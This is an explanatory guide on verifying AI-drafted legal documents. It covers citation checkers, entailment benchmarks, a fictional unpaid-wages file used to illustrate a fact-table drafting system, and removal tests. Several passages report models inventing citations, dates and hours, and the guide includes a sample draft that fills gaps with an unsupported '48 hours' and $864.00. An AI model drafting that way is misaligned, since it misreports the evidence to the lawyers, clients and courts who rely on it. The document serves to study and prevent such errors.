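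Language models are worse than ordinary software at catching altered quotations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) changed quotations in legal briefs by replacing a word or two with synonyms, so that "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations, Claude Opus 4.8 found 72%, and the small model Qwen3-8B found 31%. A program that compared the quotations with a clean copy of the opinion would find them all. It would also flag harmless slips by people, such as the "of" that one brief in the study dropped from "vesting of authority".

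Quotation matching does not test meaning. Suppose the landlord wrote in an email, "I never said I was told on the 12th." A draft that quotes him as writing "I was told on the 12th" would pass the check, because those words appear in the email in that order.

Some AI providers offer a related feature that returns source passages with the answer. Anthropic's version splits a supplied document into sentences and has the model point to the ones it relied on. The software then copies out those sentences, so the model cannot misquote them. The model can still point to a genuine sentence that doesn't support what it wrote. LexisNexis's promise about links has the same weakness. The feature helps the human reviewer, who can see the plumber's words beside the sentence about the landlord.

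### Entailment checks

An *entailment check* uses a second model to test whether a source passage supports a sentence in the draft, based on what they mean. Many versions have three possible results: supported, contradicted, or not found.

Demir notes that small models trained for narrow checks of this kind can match GPT-4 at a fraction of the cost. One well-known example is MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett published in 2024 and trained on artificial examples of subtle factual errors. A model of that size can run on a law firm's own computer.

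An automatic checker works best on one fact at a time. Suppose a draft says "The leak ruined the laptop, which the tenant needed for work," and the case file supports only the first half. A checker given the whole sentence may approve it because that half is supported. Splitting the sentence lets the checker judge "the tenant needed the laptop for work" separately.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, measured how well current models do this with legal text. They had a model write short descriptions of 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, in the style of the bracketed notes that CaseHOLD draws on. The model then altered these descriptions to produce claims that the decision contradicts and claims that it does not address. Of the 3,396 claims in the final set, half were contradicted by the decision, a quarter were not addressed by it, and a quarter were original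 descriptions. Seven models received the full decision and one claim at a time.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Contradicted claims accepted as supported | Unaddressed claims accepted as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
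| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Every model was more likely to accept a claim that the document did not address than one that it contradicted, although the difference was tiny for Gemini 3 Flash. A model can detect a contradiction by comparing two statements, but to reject an unaddressed claim, it has to establish that nothing in the document supports it.

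In one group of unaddressed claims, Demir and Canbaz added a plausible procedural detail that the decision omits, such as when someone filed a motion. These claims closely resemble the tenant's invented date. On average, the models classified 81% of them correctly, with results ranging from 45% for Llama to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These scores are encouraging and improving. The share of unaddressed claims wrongly accepted fell by about two-thirds from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, and the leading companies have since released stronger models. Gemini 3 Flash's first place calls for some caution, though, because the model collected the example notes from real briefs and appears to have written the test claims, which may have made the claims easier for it to classify.

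In a draft with 60 factual statements, five of them unsupported, a checker with the seven models' average miss rate of 15.4% would miss about 0.8 of the five (5 × 0.154). At Gemini 3 Flash's rate, roughly one such draft in six would still contain at least one unsupported statement after checking. The models also rejected 2.2% of supported claims on average, so a lawyer would get about one needless query per draft, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

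### When the checker knows too much

Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. Some involved very small changes. In others, the models seemed to rely on prior legal knowledge instead of the decision they were given.

In one example, the claim described an appeal from a conviction "involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision says only that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. That section covers leaving the scene of such an accident, so the claim is true, but the decision does not state those facts. Most models marked the claim as supported.

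The models accepted the description without looking up the section. A lawyer would look it up and regard the description as a legitimate inference, and a checker that objected to it might be a nuisance. But a checker that also accepted statements about private facts without looking them up could approve "the tenant notified the landlord in writing" because the lease requires written notice and tenants usually comply. A checker for a case file should have to identify the words that support each statement, and its sources should include the statute if the draft needs it.

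### Checking citations across a whole database

The New York test gave each checker the right document. Liu and colleagues made the task harder by requiring the checker to find the documents too. They want automatic checkers because newer models have not reliably stopped inventing citations. They gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default model. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.2% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1, which also produced more citations per document.

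The checking test used 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, with errors planted in half of the excerpts. It also included 300 case descriptions written by language models. The checkers were *agents*, models that can take a series of actions. They could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and each had up to 30 steps per excerpt.

The two main scores are *recall*, the share of planted errors that the agent found, and *precision*, the share of its warnings that were right. F1 combines them:

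F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Recall: case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall: name and citation do not match | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall: altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall: case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Recall: wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |

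Claude has the better F1, but that score treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 found 84 and raised about 122 false alarms, while Claude found 63 and raised about 20. GPT-5 therefore raised nearly five more false alarms for each additional error it caught. That is worthwhile if a false statement in a filing does more than five times the harm of a needless look-up, which it surely does. But a lawyer may stop reading GPT-5's warnings if three in five are wrong. Real briefs would usually contain fewer errors than these excerpts, so an even larger share of the warnings would be false.

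Some of the poor results come from the database. CourtListener lacked 132 genuine citations in the test set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked two-thirds of them as false. Many opinions in the database also lack page numbers, which helps explain the low scores for wrong pages. Checking against a case file avoids both problems if the checker has every document and the pages are numbered. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from CourtListener's publisher that anyone can use for this purpose, but no public tool can supply the tenant's phone log.

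### What gets past a checker

A checker that compares each sentence in a draft with its source can't detect omissions, such as the complaint leaving out the clause requiring written notice. It also doesn't test whether the source is reliable. If a police recording picks up dialogue from a television, a false sentence in the report based on that dialogue will pass the check. An argument can also be worthless even though every fact in it is accurate, as GPT-4o's output in the trade secret test showed.

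A simple majority vote among the seven models would have been less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash alone. The vote would have been right on 95.3% of the 3,396 claims, since at least four models failed on 158 of them, while Gemini 3 Flash was right on 97%. Demir and Canbaz suggest that a vote among several models could substantially reduce the risk because all seven failed on only eight claims, but a majority vote also fails when only four models are wrong.

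The eight universal failures are themselves far too many for models that err independently. Multiplying the seven overall error rates gives the chance that all seven would miss the same claim if their errors were unrelated:

0.03 × 0.05 × 0.06 × 0.07 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.19 ≈ 1 in 80 million

The labels on a few of the eight claims may be debatable, but the same things are clearly difficult for the models. Demir's agreement gate also had this weakness.

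A model is likely to be worst at catching inventions in its own draft. Whatever led it to invent a date such as "12 January" may also make that date look plausible on review. Suppose a writer invents something in 10% of its statements and a checker misses 15% of inventions in general. If the checker misses this writer's inventions at the same rate, 1.5% of the writer's statements are inventions that get through. If it misses 60% of them, the figure is 6%, although the checker's score on a public benchmark hasn't changed. An office should therefore test a checker on errors that its own drafting model makes.

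Checking the draft with a model from another company may help, but ordinary software differs more from the model that wrote it. A program that searches the tenant's file for "12 January" can detect that the date is missing, however natural the sentence containing it sounds.

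## Building a constrained drafting system for one small case file

A draft is easier to check if, before writing, the drafting system records which words in the file support each fact. This section uses a small, made-up claim for unpaid wages to show how such a system could work. The sample drafts are illustrations, not test results.

Maya Torres worked for a bakery that, she says, did not pay her final wages. Her file has four parts:

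- The contract: "This agreement is between Harbor Lane Bakery LLC, 40 Dock Street, and Maya Torres. Employment starts on 6 October 2025. The hourly rate is $18.00. Normal hours are 24 per week. Wages for each month are payable by the 5th of the following month."
- A payslip: "Pay period 1–28 February 2026. Hours: 96. Gross pay: $1,728.00."
- Two text messages from Dan Price, the manager: "Thanks for doing the early shift today" (7 March 2026) and "Your last shift was Sunday 15 March" (16 March 2026).
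- Torres's note: "My last day was Saturday 14 March. I got February's money but they never paid me for March. I asked Dan for it more than once."

### Listing the facts the claim needs

The system starts from a list of required facts, which a lawyer writes once for each type of claim, much like the slots in a template.

| Required fact | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Worker's name | Maya Torres |
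| 2. Employer's legal name | Harbor Lane Bakery LLC |
| 3. Employer's address | 40 Dock Street |
| 4. Start date | 6 October 2025 |
| 5. Hourly rate | $18.00 |
| 6. When wages fall due | By the 5th of the following month |
| 7. Last month paid | February 2026 |
| 8. Work done in the unpaid period | An early shift on 7 March 2026 |
| 9. Last working day | 14 or 15 March 2026 |
| 10. Non-payment | Torres's statement that the bakery never paid her for March |
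| 11. Hours worked in March | Nothing |
| 12. Date Torres asked for payment | Nothing |

Nine of the twelve facts have support, one is in conflict and two are missing. The lawyer should also mark the essential facts, which here might be the parties, the hourly rate, the work in March, the hours and the non-payment. In this example, we assume that the claim can succeed without the date on which Torres asked for her money.

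A model then looks for each fact in the file and enters it in a form. Developers can force a model's answer into a fixed set of fields, but OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that the model will always try to fit the form, which can lead to invented values when the input is unrelated to it. OpenAI's feature requires an entry in every field, so if the field for March hours accepts only a number, the model must enter one even when the file doesn't give the hours. A developer can also allow "null", meaning no value. *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) suggests telling the model to use null for anything the source does not contain "rather than guessing", then to scan the source again for missed facts.

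### The fact table

The completed form becomes a *fact table*, a list of facts extracted from the record, each with its exact source passage. These are some of its rows:

| Row | Fact | Exact passage | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hourly rate: $18.00 | "The hourly rate is $18.00." | Contract | Documented |
| 7 | Last month paid: February 2026 | "Pay period 1–28 February 2026"; "I got February's money" | Payslip; Torres's note | Documented |
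| 9a | Last working day: 14 March 2026 | "My last day was Saturday 14 March." | Torres's note | Disputed |
| 9b | Last working day: 15 March 2026 | "Your last shift was Sunday 15 March" | Price's text, 16 March 2026 | Disputed |
| 10 | No wages paid for March | "they never paid me for March" | Torres's note | Asserted by the client |

"Documented" means that something other than the client's account supports the fact, though the fact may still be false. "Asserted by the client" means that only her account supports it, and "disputed" means that the sources disagree. The lawyer can therefore see that only Torres's statement supports the non-payment, on which the whole claim depends, so a bank statement would help.

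*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (Lee, 2026) proposes a similar design for minor traffic prosecutions. A language model extracts the facts and links each one to a passage, which the prosecutor sees highlighted in the original document. Every fact starts as unapproved, and only those the prosecutor approves reach the later stages, where ordinary software calculates the fine and a model drafts the papers. Lee has not yet built the full system. The paper names unpaid-wage cases as a possible extension.

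Other projects use parts of the same method. *Gavel* (2026), which evaluates summaries of legal cases, has a model fill in a checklist and give the exact words, document and location for each piece of evidence. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) describes an audit of research datasets in which an AI agent had to quote the sentence each answer depended on. The agent was not allowed to fill in fields from prior knowledge, and had to state what was missing instead of inferring it.

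The passage should come from the file itself, because models often change small details when they copy. In *What Are the Facts?* (2025), Bendová, Knap and colleagues used Gemini Flash 2.0 to extract the description of the crime from Slovak criminal judgments. Of 100 extracts compared with the originals, only 26 were identical, although another 71 were at least 95% the same. Even a one-character change can matter, such as 14 March becoming 15 March. The researchers' program therefore searched each judgment for the closest passage and stored that text instead of the model's. The search also revealed any extract that had no close match in the source.

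This guarantees that the words come from the file, but the model may still pick the wrong passage. In a test on 400 judgments, the model's extract matched the passage that law students had marked, to within 5%, in 91.75% of cases. Five judgments produced no extract because they were too long or set off the provider's content filter, which may have reacted to subjects such as narcotics. A drafting system has to report that the extraction failed. If it records the fact as missing instead, the client will be asked for information that is already in her file.

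The table also should not treat a gap in the file as proof that something didn't happen. Torres's file has no payslip for March, but the bakery may have issued one that she lost. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns developers that absence of evidence "shouldn't automatically become a factual 'no'". Row 10 therefore cites what Torres wrote, not the missing payslip.

### Asking about the gaps

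A simple program can now compare the list with the table. It finds no row for the March hours or for the date of the request, and two rows for the last working day. Torres gets three questions:

- "How many hours did you work for Harbor Lane Bakery in March 2026? A rota, a diary or messages about shifts would help."
- "When did you ask Dan Price for your March wages?"
- "Your note gives Saturday 14 March as your last day. A message from Dan Price gives Sunday 15 March. Which days did you work that weekend?"

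Each question has an "I don't know" button. The third question shows Torres the other side's version, which would be risky if she had not already given her own. She also has a reason to think about that version carefully, because if Price is right, she may have forgotten a day's pay.

Developer guidance mostly supports asking short, specific questions. OpenAI suggests telling GPT-5.5 to ask for "the smallest missing field", and Singh and Okcular recommend no more than three questions. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, written for its newest models, includes a prompt that tells the model, when details are unclear, to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them and continue. This is sensible for programming, where someone can undo a wrong guess. An assumed number of hours is hard to take back after a court filing, so a drafting system needs to ask for missing facts by default.

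The same guide describes a tool that is more useful here. It lets the model ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. For example, the system could draft the paragraph about the contract while Torres looks for her rota.

If she finds the rota and replies "52 hours", that becomes row 11, asserted by the client, with the rota as a further source if she uploads it. The program then calculates the sum:

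52 hours × $18.00 = $936.00

The result gets its own row, which lists rows 5 and 11 as its inputs. The due date for the March wages, 5 April 2026, also needs a calculated row because it does not appear in the file. Without these rows, the later checks would reject correct figures.

### Writing from named rows

Suppose Torres has not replied yet. The model receives the fact table instead of the whole file, and must attach row numbers to every factual sentence. A good paragraph would look like this:

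> Maya Torres began work for Harbor Lane Bakery LLC on 6 October 2025 at $18.00 an hour (rows 1, 2, 4, 5). The bakery paid her for February 2026 (row 7). Torres states that it has not paid her for March (row 10). She recalls that her last working day was 14 March 2026, while a text message from the manager gives 15 March (rows 9a, 9b). In March she worked [HOURS: not in the file; a rota, timesheet or payroll record would supply this] and she claims [TOTAL: the program will calculate this from the hours].

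The row numbers are for the reviewer, and the program removes them from the final document.

The model could write a much smoother paragraph by ignoring the gaps:

> Maya Torres was a dedicated employee of Harbor Lane Bakery LLC until 14 March 2026. She worked 48 hours in March, for which the bakery owes her $864.00. When her wages fell due on 5 April 2026 she asked for payment, but the bakery refused.

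The 48 hours come from the contract, which sets normal hours at 24 a week for two weeks of work, and 48 hours at $18.00 is $864.00. The arithmetic is correct and both inputs are in the file, but Torres did not work her normal hours. The date given for her wage request is also wrong, because 5 April is the day the wages fell due.

Row numbers are a kind of citation. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* recommends giving each source passage a stable label, putting the label at the end of the sentence it supports, and forbidding labels that don't exist. Software can enforce the last rule by restricting the model to a fixed list of row numbers, though the model can still cite the wrong row. Anthropic warns that when its own citation feature is used, a model that has to structure its response in a particular way is unlikely to cite anything unless the developer explicitly asks for citations within that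 structure.

A stricter method is to have the model write the name of a field, such as "hourly rate", and let the program insert "$18.00", so the model never types the number. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) found that people took an average of 1.98 minutes to decide whether an example of this kind of text was correct, compared with 2.50 minutes for ordinary generated text. Saving a fifth of the checking time may let a busy lawyer check everything rather than a sample.

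Longer documents create another risk. *Structured Legal Document Generation in India* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proposes section titles for the user to edit, then writes the sections one at a time. To keep the document coherent, it stores the model's summary of each finished section and supplies the relevant summaries when writing later ones. The model then uses its own draft as a source, so if an early section invents 48 hours, a later one can calculate the debt from that figure and look consistent. In Torres's case, the model should take its facts from the table every time and use earlier sections only for tone and order.

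The template must also allow an incomplete answer. Lee's prompt for a police report forbids the model from inventing facts but requires seven sections, and it gives no instruction for a section with nothing to put in it. Another of the prompts requires a document to end by recommending indictment, which fixes the conclusion before the model processes the facts, even if a prosecutor has carefully approved them.

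### Checking in order

The checks run from the simplest to the most difficult:

1. The program confirms that every factual sentence cites rows in the table.
2. It compares the names, dates, sums and quotations in each sentence with the cited rows.
3. It flags any sentence that cites only one side of a disputed fact.
4. An entailment check tests whether the cited passages support the sentence's meaning.
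5. The program blocks release while the draft contains a placeholder, a failed check or a row that nobody has approved.

The model-based check comes late because exact checks cost almost nothing and aren't swayed by plausible wording.

Exact matching first has to put values into a common format, so that "6 Oct 2025" matches "6 October 2025", but it should not go much further. *STAGE* (2026) describes a check on data that a model has generated from a table. The check accepts a value that isn't in the table if all its separate words are. That helps with company names but is dangerous for dates. On Torres's file, an invented date of 6 March 2026 would pass, because the file contains a "6" in the start date, a "March" in her note and a "2026" on the payslip.

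The comparison should be with the cited row, not the whole file. *VERDICT* (2026) reports a check on data that a system had extracted from chemistry articles. Of 235 numbers, 216 appeared word for word in the source article, and 15 more appeared there but belonged in a different field. Those 15 would also have passed a search of the whole article. In the wages claim, the equivalent mistake would be using the February payslip's 96 hours and $1,728.00 for March. Both figures are in the file, but row 7 quotes only the pay period, so neither is in any row of the table. Quoting short passages makes this check stricter, but the reviewer should be able to open the surrounding text.

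Exact matching works much less well on prose. The *VERDICT* test counted a snippet as well supported if more than 80% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the article. Only 325 of 653 snippets passed, and 115 had no eight-word sequence in common with it. The reason is not established, and some of those snippets may be accurate paraphrases. Sentences about what happened therefore need the entailment check too.

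In the smooth paragraph about Torres, exact matching would catch "48 hours" and "$864.00", which are in no row, and the check on disputed facts would catch the unexplained choice of 14 March. "5 April 2026" would pass both checks because it has a calculated row, so the entailment check would have to catch that the row doesn't concern a request for payment. The entailment check should also catch "dedicated" and "refused". Torres wrote that she asked more than once and that the bakery never paid, but this doesn't establish a refusal, because the bakery may have ignored her or promised to pay later.

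The system must also remove the unsupported claims it finds and mark the gaps. Singh and Okcular suggest that for legal and other high-risk answers, the model should look for specific numbers without support, then "soften or qualify them" and state its assumptions. In a wages claim, that would turn an unsupported "48 hours" into "approximately 48 hours", which is still unsupported and is harder to challenge. In the better procedure in Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, the model looks for a direct quotation to support each claim in its draft, removes any claim without one, and marks the spot with empty brackets. Empty brackets don't show what is missing, so the placeholder for Torres's hours names the fact and the documents that could supply it.

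### Choosing a response to missing information

A system needs a fixed rule for handling gaps in the case file, because a model left to decide each time may choose whatever makes the paragraph read best. The model should first ask about the gap. If that doesn't settle the matter, its response should depend on what is wrong and how much the document needs the fact.

| Situation | Response | Wording in Torres's case |
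|---|---|---|
| Someone who can be reached may know | Ask | "How many hours did you work in March 2026? A rota, a diary or messages about shifts would help." |
| The document needs the fact, which exists but is not in the file | Leave a placeholder and block release | "[HOURS WORKED IN MARCH 2026: not in the file. A rota, timesheet or payroll record would supply this.]" |
| The document can do without the fact | Omit the sentence or the detail | "Torres asked Dan Price for her March wages more than once." |
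| The sources still conflict | Present both versions | "Torres recalls that her last working day was 14 March 2026. A text message from the manager gives 15 March." |
| An essential element has no support | Decline the document | "This file does not support a claim for March wages, because nothing in it shows that Maya Torres worked after 28 February 2026. A rota, a message about a shift or her own account of the days she worked would supply this." |

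The last row describes a different file, since in this one Torres's note and Price's messages show that she worked in March. The system should use a placeholder only if the file shows that there is something to fill in, and otherwise decline. A blank for the number of hours implies that Torres worked some. If nothing in the file supports that, the blank is misleading, and a client in a hurry may fill it in.

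When the system omits a detail, it should list the omission in a note to the lawyer, outside the document. The date of the request, for example, may be unnecessary for the claim but useful for claiming interest, and the lawyer can decide whether to include it only if they know it was left out.

When sources conflict, OpenAI's advice on citations is to cite both and describe the disagreement accurately. The drafting prompt in *PLawBench* (2026), a test based on Chinese legal practice, instead instructs the model to identify *and correct* factual inconsistencies in a client's story. Correcting the story is reasonable if the client has mixed up "plaintiff" and "defendant". But if the model corrects the last working day, it decides a question of fact that may end up before a judge.

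The final draft need not present both versions. Lawyers don't usually argue both sides of a fact in their own client's claim, and once Torres sees the message, she may remember the Sunday shift. The lawyer might also settle on "on or about 14 March 2026", a common way of pleading an uncertain date. But a person who knows about the conflict should make that choice. Until then, if a deadline runs from the last working day, it would be prudent to count from 14 March, because the earlier date gives the earlier deadline.

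If a prosecutor approves two sentencing factors that cannot both apply, the software in Lee's design halts, highlights them and sends them back. It can detect the conflict because someone has written a rule that the two factors exclude each other. In Torres's case, the rule is that a person has only one last working day.

### Compared with a one-line instruction

Building this system takes much more work than adding "use only the facts in the file" to a prompt. That instruction probably helps, and Anthropic recommends it, but as one technique among several.

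Even a model that obeyed the instruction could calculate the 48 hours using only the facts in the file. The instruction doesn't distinguish between an inference a reader could retrace, such as the due date of 5 April, and one that needs an extra assumption, such as Torres having worked her normal hours. It also doesn't produce a record of where each fact came from, so the reviewer has to search the file again for every sentence.

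*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that a Taiwanese hospital network found a similar instruction inadequate for vital signs in nurses' handover notes. In early tests, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers changed the prompts to restrict the model to the supplied input and forbid new values, and they required a nurse to review and confirm each note. They still considered the remaining risk clinically unacceptable for vital signs, so the system now displays those numbers directly from the record instead of using the model. The developers kept using the model for findings from examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

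The report of this decision doesn't show how often the instruction failed. But the invented average, like the 48 hours, is a plausible calculation that nobody asked for. The solution was also the same as having a program insert "$18.00".

Not every product lets you set the temperature to zero as a supplementary measure. OpenAI tells developers moving to GPT-6.2 to remove the temperature setting from their requests because the new models don't support it.

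A one-line instruction may be enough for a rough chronology that a lawyer will read alongside the file. The fuller system makes more sense for an office that files many claims of the same kind, because the lawyer writes the list of required facts only once.

### How small error rates add up

A low error rate per sentence can still mean that most documents contain an error. Suppose 1% of the factual sentences in a model's drafts are unsupported, a document has 120 of them, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 120 have support is 0.99 multiplied by itself 120 times, so the chance of at least one unsupported sentence is

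1 − 0.99¹²⁰ = 1 − 0.299 ≈ 70%

If a check catches nine in ten of these errors, the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%:

1 − 0.999¹²⁰ = 1 − 0.887 ≈ 11%

An error rate of 1% is realistic for at least one similar task. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical notes and found that 1.47% were hallucinated. They judged 44% of those serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. The rate for legal drafts may be higher or lower.

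| Unsupported sentences before checking | 15 sentences, no check | 15 sentences, checked | 120 sentences, no check | 120 sentences, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 1.5% | 70% | 11% |
| 1.47% | 20% | 2.2% | 83% | 16% |

Torres's claim might have 15 factual sentences, so it is much less likely to contain an error than an appeal brief with the same error rate. To bring the brief's risk down to 1%, the checks would have to catch more than 99 in 100 errors, which is a reason to use several kinds of check.

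Errors are probably not independent, because one invention often leads to another. If they always came in blocks of four sentences, the 120 sentences would form 30 blocks, and the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Fewer documents would contain errors, but each one that did would contain at least four.

A checker that tends to miss the writer's own errors is more worrying. If it misses 60% of the invented facts, the rate falls only from 1% to 0.6%, and the longer document still has a 51% chance of containing at least one.

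### What the controls cannot fix

If the bakery did pay Torres for March, the system will still repeat her statement that it did not and correctly cite her note, so someone has to ask for the bank statement to check.

Extraction errors can also pass every later check. If the contract is a scan and the software reads "$18.00" as "$16.00", the wrong figure will appear in both the fact table and the draft, so exact matching won't catch it. For a file this small, the lawyer can compare each row of the table with an image of the original page.

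Omissions are harder to detect, because the system looks only for facts on its list. Suppose Price had also written, "I gave you $200 in cash on the 10th." The list has no line for part payments, so the claim could leave out a fact that the bakery will certainly raise. Asgari and colleagues found an omission rate of 3.45% in the clinical notes, more than twice the rate of hallucination. An easy precaution is to show the reviewer every passage in the file that no row uses. Torres's lawyer could read those in a minute or two, but in a file of thousands of pages, the unused passages would make up most of it.

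The system also depends on people approving the rows carefully. About thirteen rows take a few minutes, but someone facing 300 will be tempted to approve them all at once. The dataset audit in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* reduced this burden by having two AI agents work out each fact again from the records and a third reconcile their answers. The researchers then made the final decision only where the agents disagreed or the third had low confidence. This directs human attention to the doubtful rows, but it can miss mistakes that the agents share, as Demir's agreement gate can.

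## Testing the system by removing facts from the file

The sample drafts of Maya Torres's wages claim show how a drafting system should handle a gap, but not how often it would do so correctly. An office can measure that with a *removal test*. The tester deletes a needed fact from the file, runs the system, and checks whether the draft shows the gap or fills it with an invented fact. The tester knows exactly what is missing, which isn't the case with most real files.

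### Building the cases

The test starts from a complete file, but Torres's lacks her March hours and the date she asked for her wages. The tester adds a rota showing 52 hours, with a last shift on Saturday 14 March, and a text message of 8 April 2026 in which she asks the manager, Dan Price, for her wages. The tester also changes Price's message about her last shift to say 14 March, so that the sources no longer conflict. The file now supports all twelve required facts. This version is the *control*, and the system should draft the whole claim from it without leaving a gap or asking a question.

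Each test case is a copy of the control with one required fact removed from every document that contains it. These are some of the deletions:

| Fact removed | Where the tester must delete it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's address | Contract | Ask, then leave a placeholder |
| Hourly rate | Contract; gross pay on the payslip | Ask, then leave placeholders for the rate and the total |
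| Hours worked in March | Rota | Ask, then leave placeholders for the hours and the total |
| Date Torres asked for payment | Her text message | Write that she asked more than once, and tell the lawyer that the date is missing |
| Any work in March | Rota; both of Price's messages; the last working day in her note | Decline the document |

The tester writes down the correct responses before running the system, because someone who reads a smooth draft first may be tempted to decide that the missing date didn't matter. Some facts can't be removed without removing others. In the last row, deleting all the work in March also removes the hours and the last working day.

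After each deletion, the tester should search the file for other forms of the fact, such as "eighteen dollars" or a document named "rota_52_hours". The edit must not leave an obvious gap, because "The hourly rate is ." shows the model which fact is missing. For a large test, a language model can do the editing. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives a prompt for removing one piece of information from a short question. The model must not add or restate any other detail, and it must judge whether the edited text is still coherent. The prompt was written for questions about social bias, but the same rules suit a case file.

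Removing too many facts from the file makes the test easy. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) compares two ways of making maths problems unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* deleted everything except the final question, while TreeCut, a 2025 test, removed a single needed statement and left the rest. TreeCut is the better model for a legal test because single missing facts were the hardest gaps to notice in the Colorado benefit claims.

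The tester also has to play the client and answer "I don't know" to any question about the deleted fact. Lauritsen and Westermann did not do this in their experiment.

### Five traps

Simple deletions catch a system that invents freely. Other changes to the control file test for less obvious mistakes.

| Trap | Change to the control | What the draft should do |
|---|---|---|
| The fact can still be inferred | Delete the hourly rate from the contract but leave the payslip alone | Use the rate that the payslip implies for February, and ask whether it applied in March |
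| A similar fact belongs to someone else | Delete Torres's line from the rota but add a colleague's 38 hours | Leave a placeholder for Torres's hours |
| The request contains a false assumption | Ask for a paragraph about the day the bakery refused to pay | Point out that the file records no refusal |
| The form demands every field | Delete the hours and require a number in that field | Report the gap instead of entering a number |
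| A date has changed | Make wages payable by the 20th instead of the 5th | Give 20 April 2026 as the due date |

Graders can also get the inference trap wrong. The payslip shows $1,728.00 for 96 hours, which is $18.00 an hour, so a grader who forgets this will mark a correct calculation as a fabrication. But the payslip covers only February, so a draft that applies its rate to March should say that it assumes the rate did not change.

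The colleague's hours imitate real files, which often contain the right kind of fact about the wrong person. *CRiT-QA* (2026) uses a similar method for general questions, adding misleading paragraphs to documents with altered facts. Both models scored zero when asked the questions without any documents, which confirmed that they couldn't answer from memory. A legal test needs the same check if its case file has ever been online, because a model may have learned the file in training.

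The false assumption is worth testing in several versions because clients and lawyers often make such mistakes. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* identifies a model that builds on these mistakes as the most probable bad outcome.

Changing a date in the file shows whether the system uses the date it is given or fills in one that seems likely. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) made pairs of documents that differed in one invented fact and asked the same question about each. In the wages test, one copy of the contract makes wages payable by the 5th and the other by the 20th. The two drafts should give different due dates but otherwise state the same facts.

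The same paper also altered well-known facts, such as the location of a landmark, and counted how often the model gave the real answer instead of the one in the text. A legal equivalent would be to change the pay rate in both the contract and the payslip to $6.00 an hour, which is below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The system should point this out to the lawyer, but a draft that says the contract promised $7.25 misstates the evidence.

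### Four measures instead of one score

A draft from a file with a missing fact can have one of three results. The system may invent the fact, leave it out without telling anyone, or flag the gap. A complete file tests for the opposite mistake, flagging a gap that isn't there. This gives four measures:

fabrication rate = missing-fact cases with an invented fact ÷ all missing-fact cases

silent omission rate = missing-fact cases where nothing reveals the gap ÷ all missing-fact cases

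correct abstention rate = missing-fact cases where the system names the gap ÷ all missing-fact cases

over-refusal rate = complete cases with a needless gap, question or refusal ÷ all complete cases

The abstention ratio in the 2025 trade secret experiment corresponds to the third of these, and did not separate invention from omission.

The grader needs rules for mixed results. If a draft leaves a placeholder for the hours but claims a total of $864.00, it counts as a fabrication, because a draft is graded by its worst result. Using the colleague's 38 hours also counts as a fabrication, and the grader notes that it was a misattribution. A general warning that "some information may be missing" doesn't count as abstention, because it doesn't identify what the lawyer should look for. Leaving out an inessential date counts as abstention if the system reports the omission in the note to the lawyer.

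Suppose a system drafts 300 claims with a missing fact. It invents the fact in 6, silently omits it in 9 and flags it in 285. Its fabrication rate is 2%, its silent omission rate is 3% and its correct abstention rate is 95%. In 300 complete cases it asks needlessly in 30, an over-refusal rate of 10%, and gets the rest right. Its overall accuracy is

(285 + 270) ÷ 600 = 92.5%

A very different system could have the same accuracy:

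| | Cautious system | Bold system |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact: invented | 6 | 40 |
| Missing fact: silently omitted | 9 | 5 |
| Missing fact: flagged | 285 | 255 |
| Complete file: asked needlessly | 30 | 0 |
| Complete file: drafted correctly | 270 | 300 |
| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% |

The bold system invents facts almost seven times as often, but never annoys anyone with a needless question.

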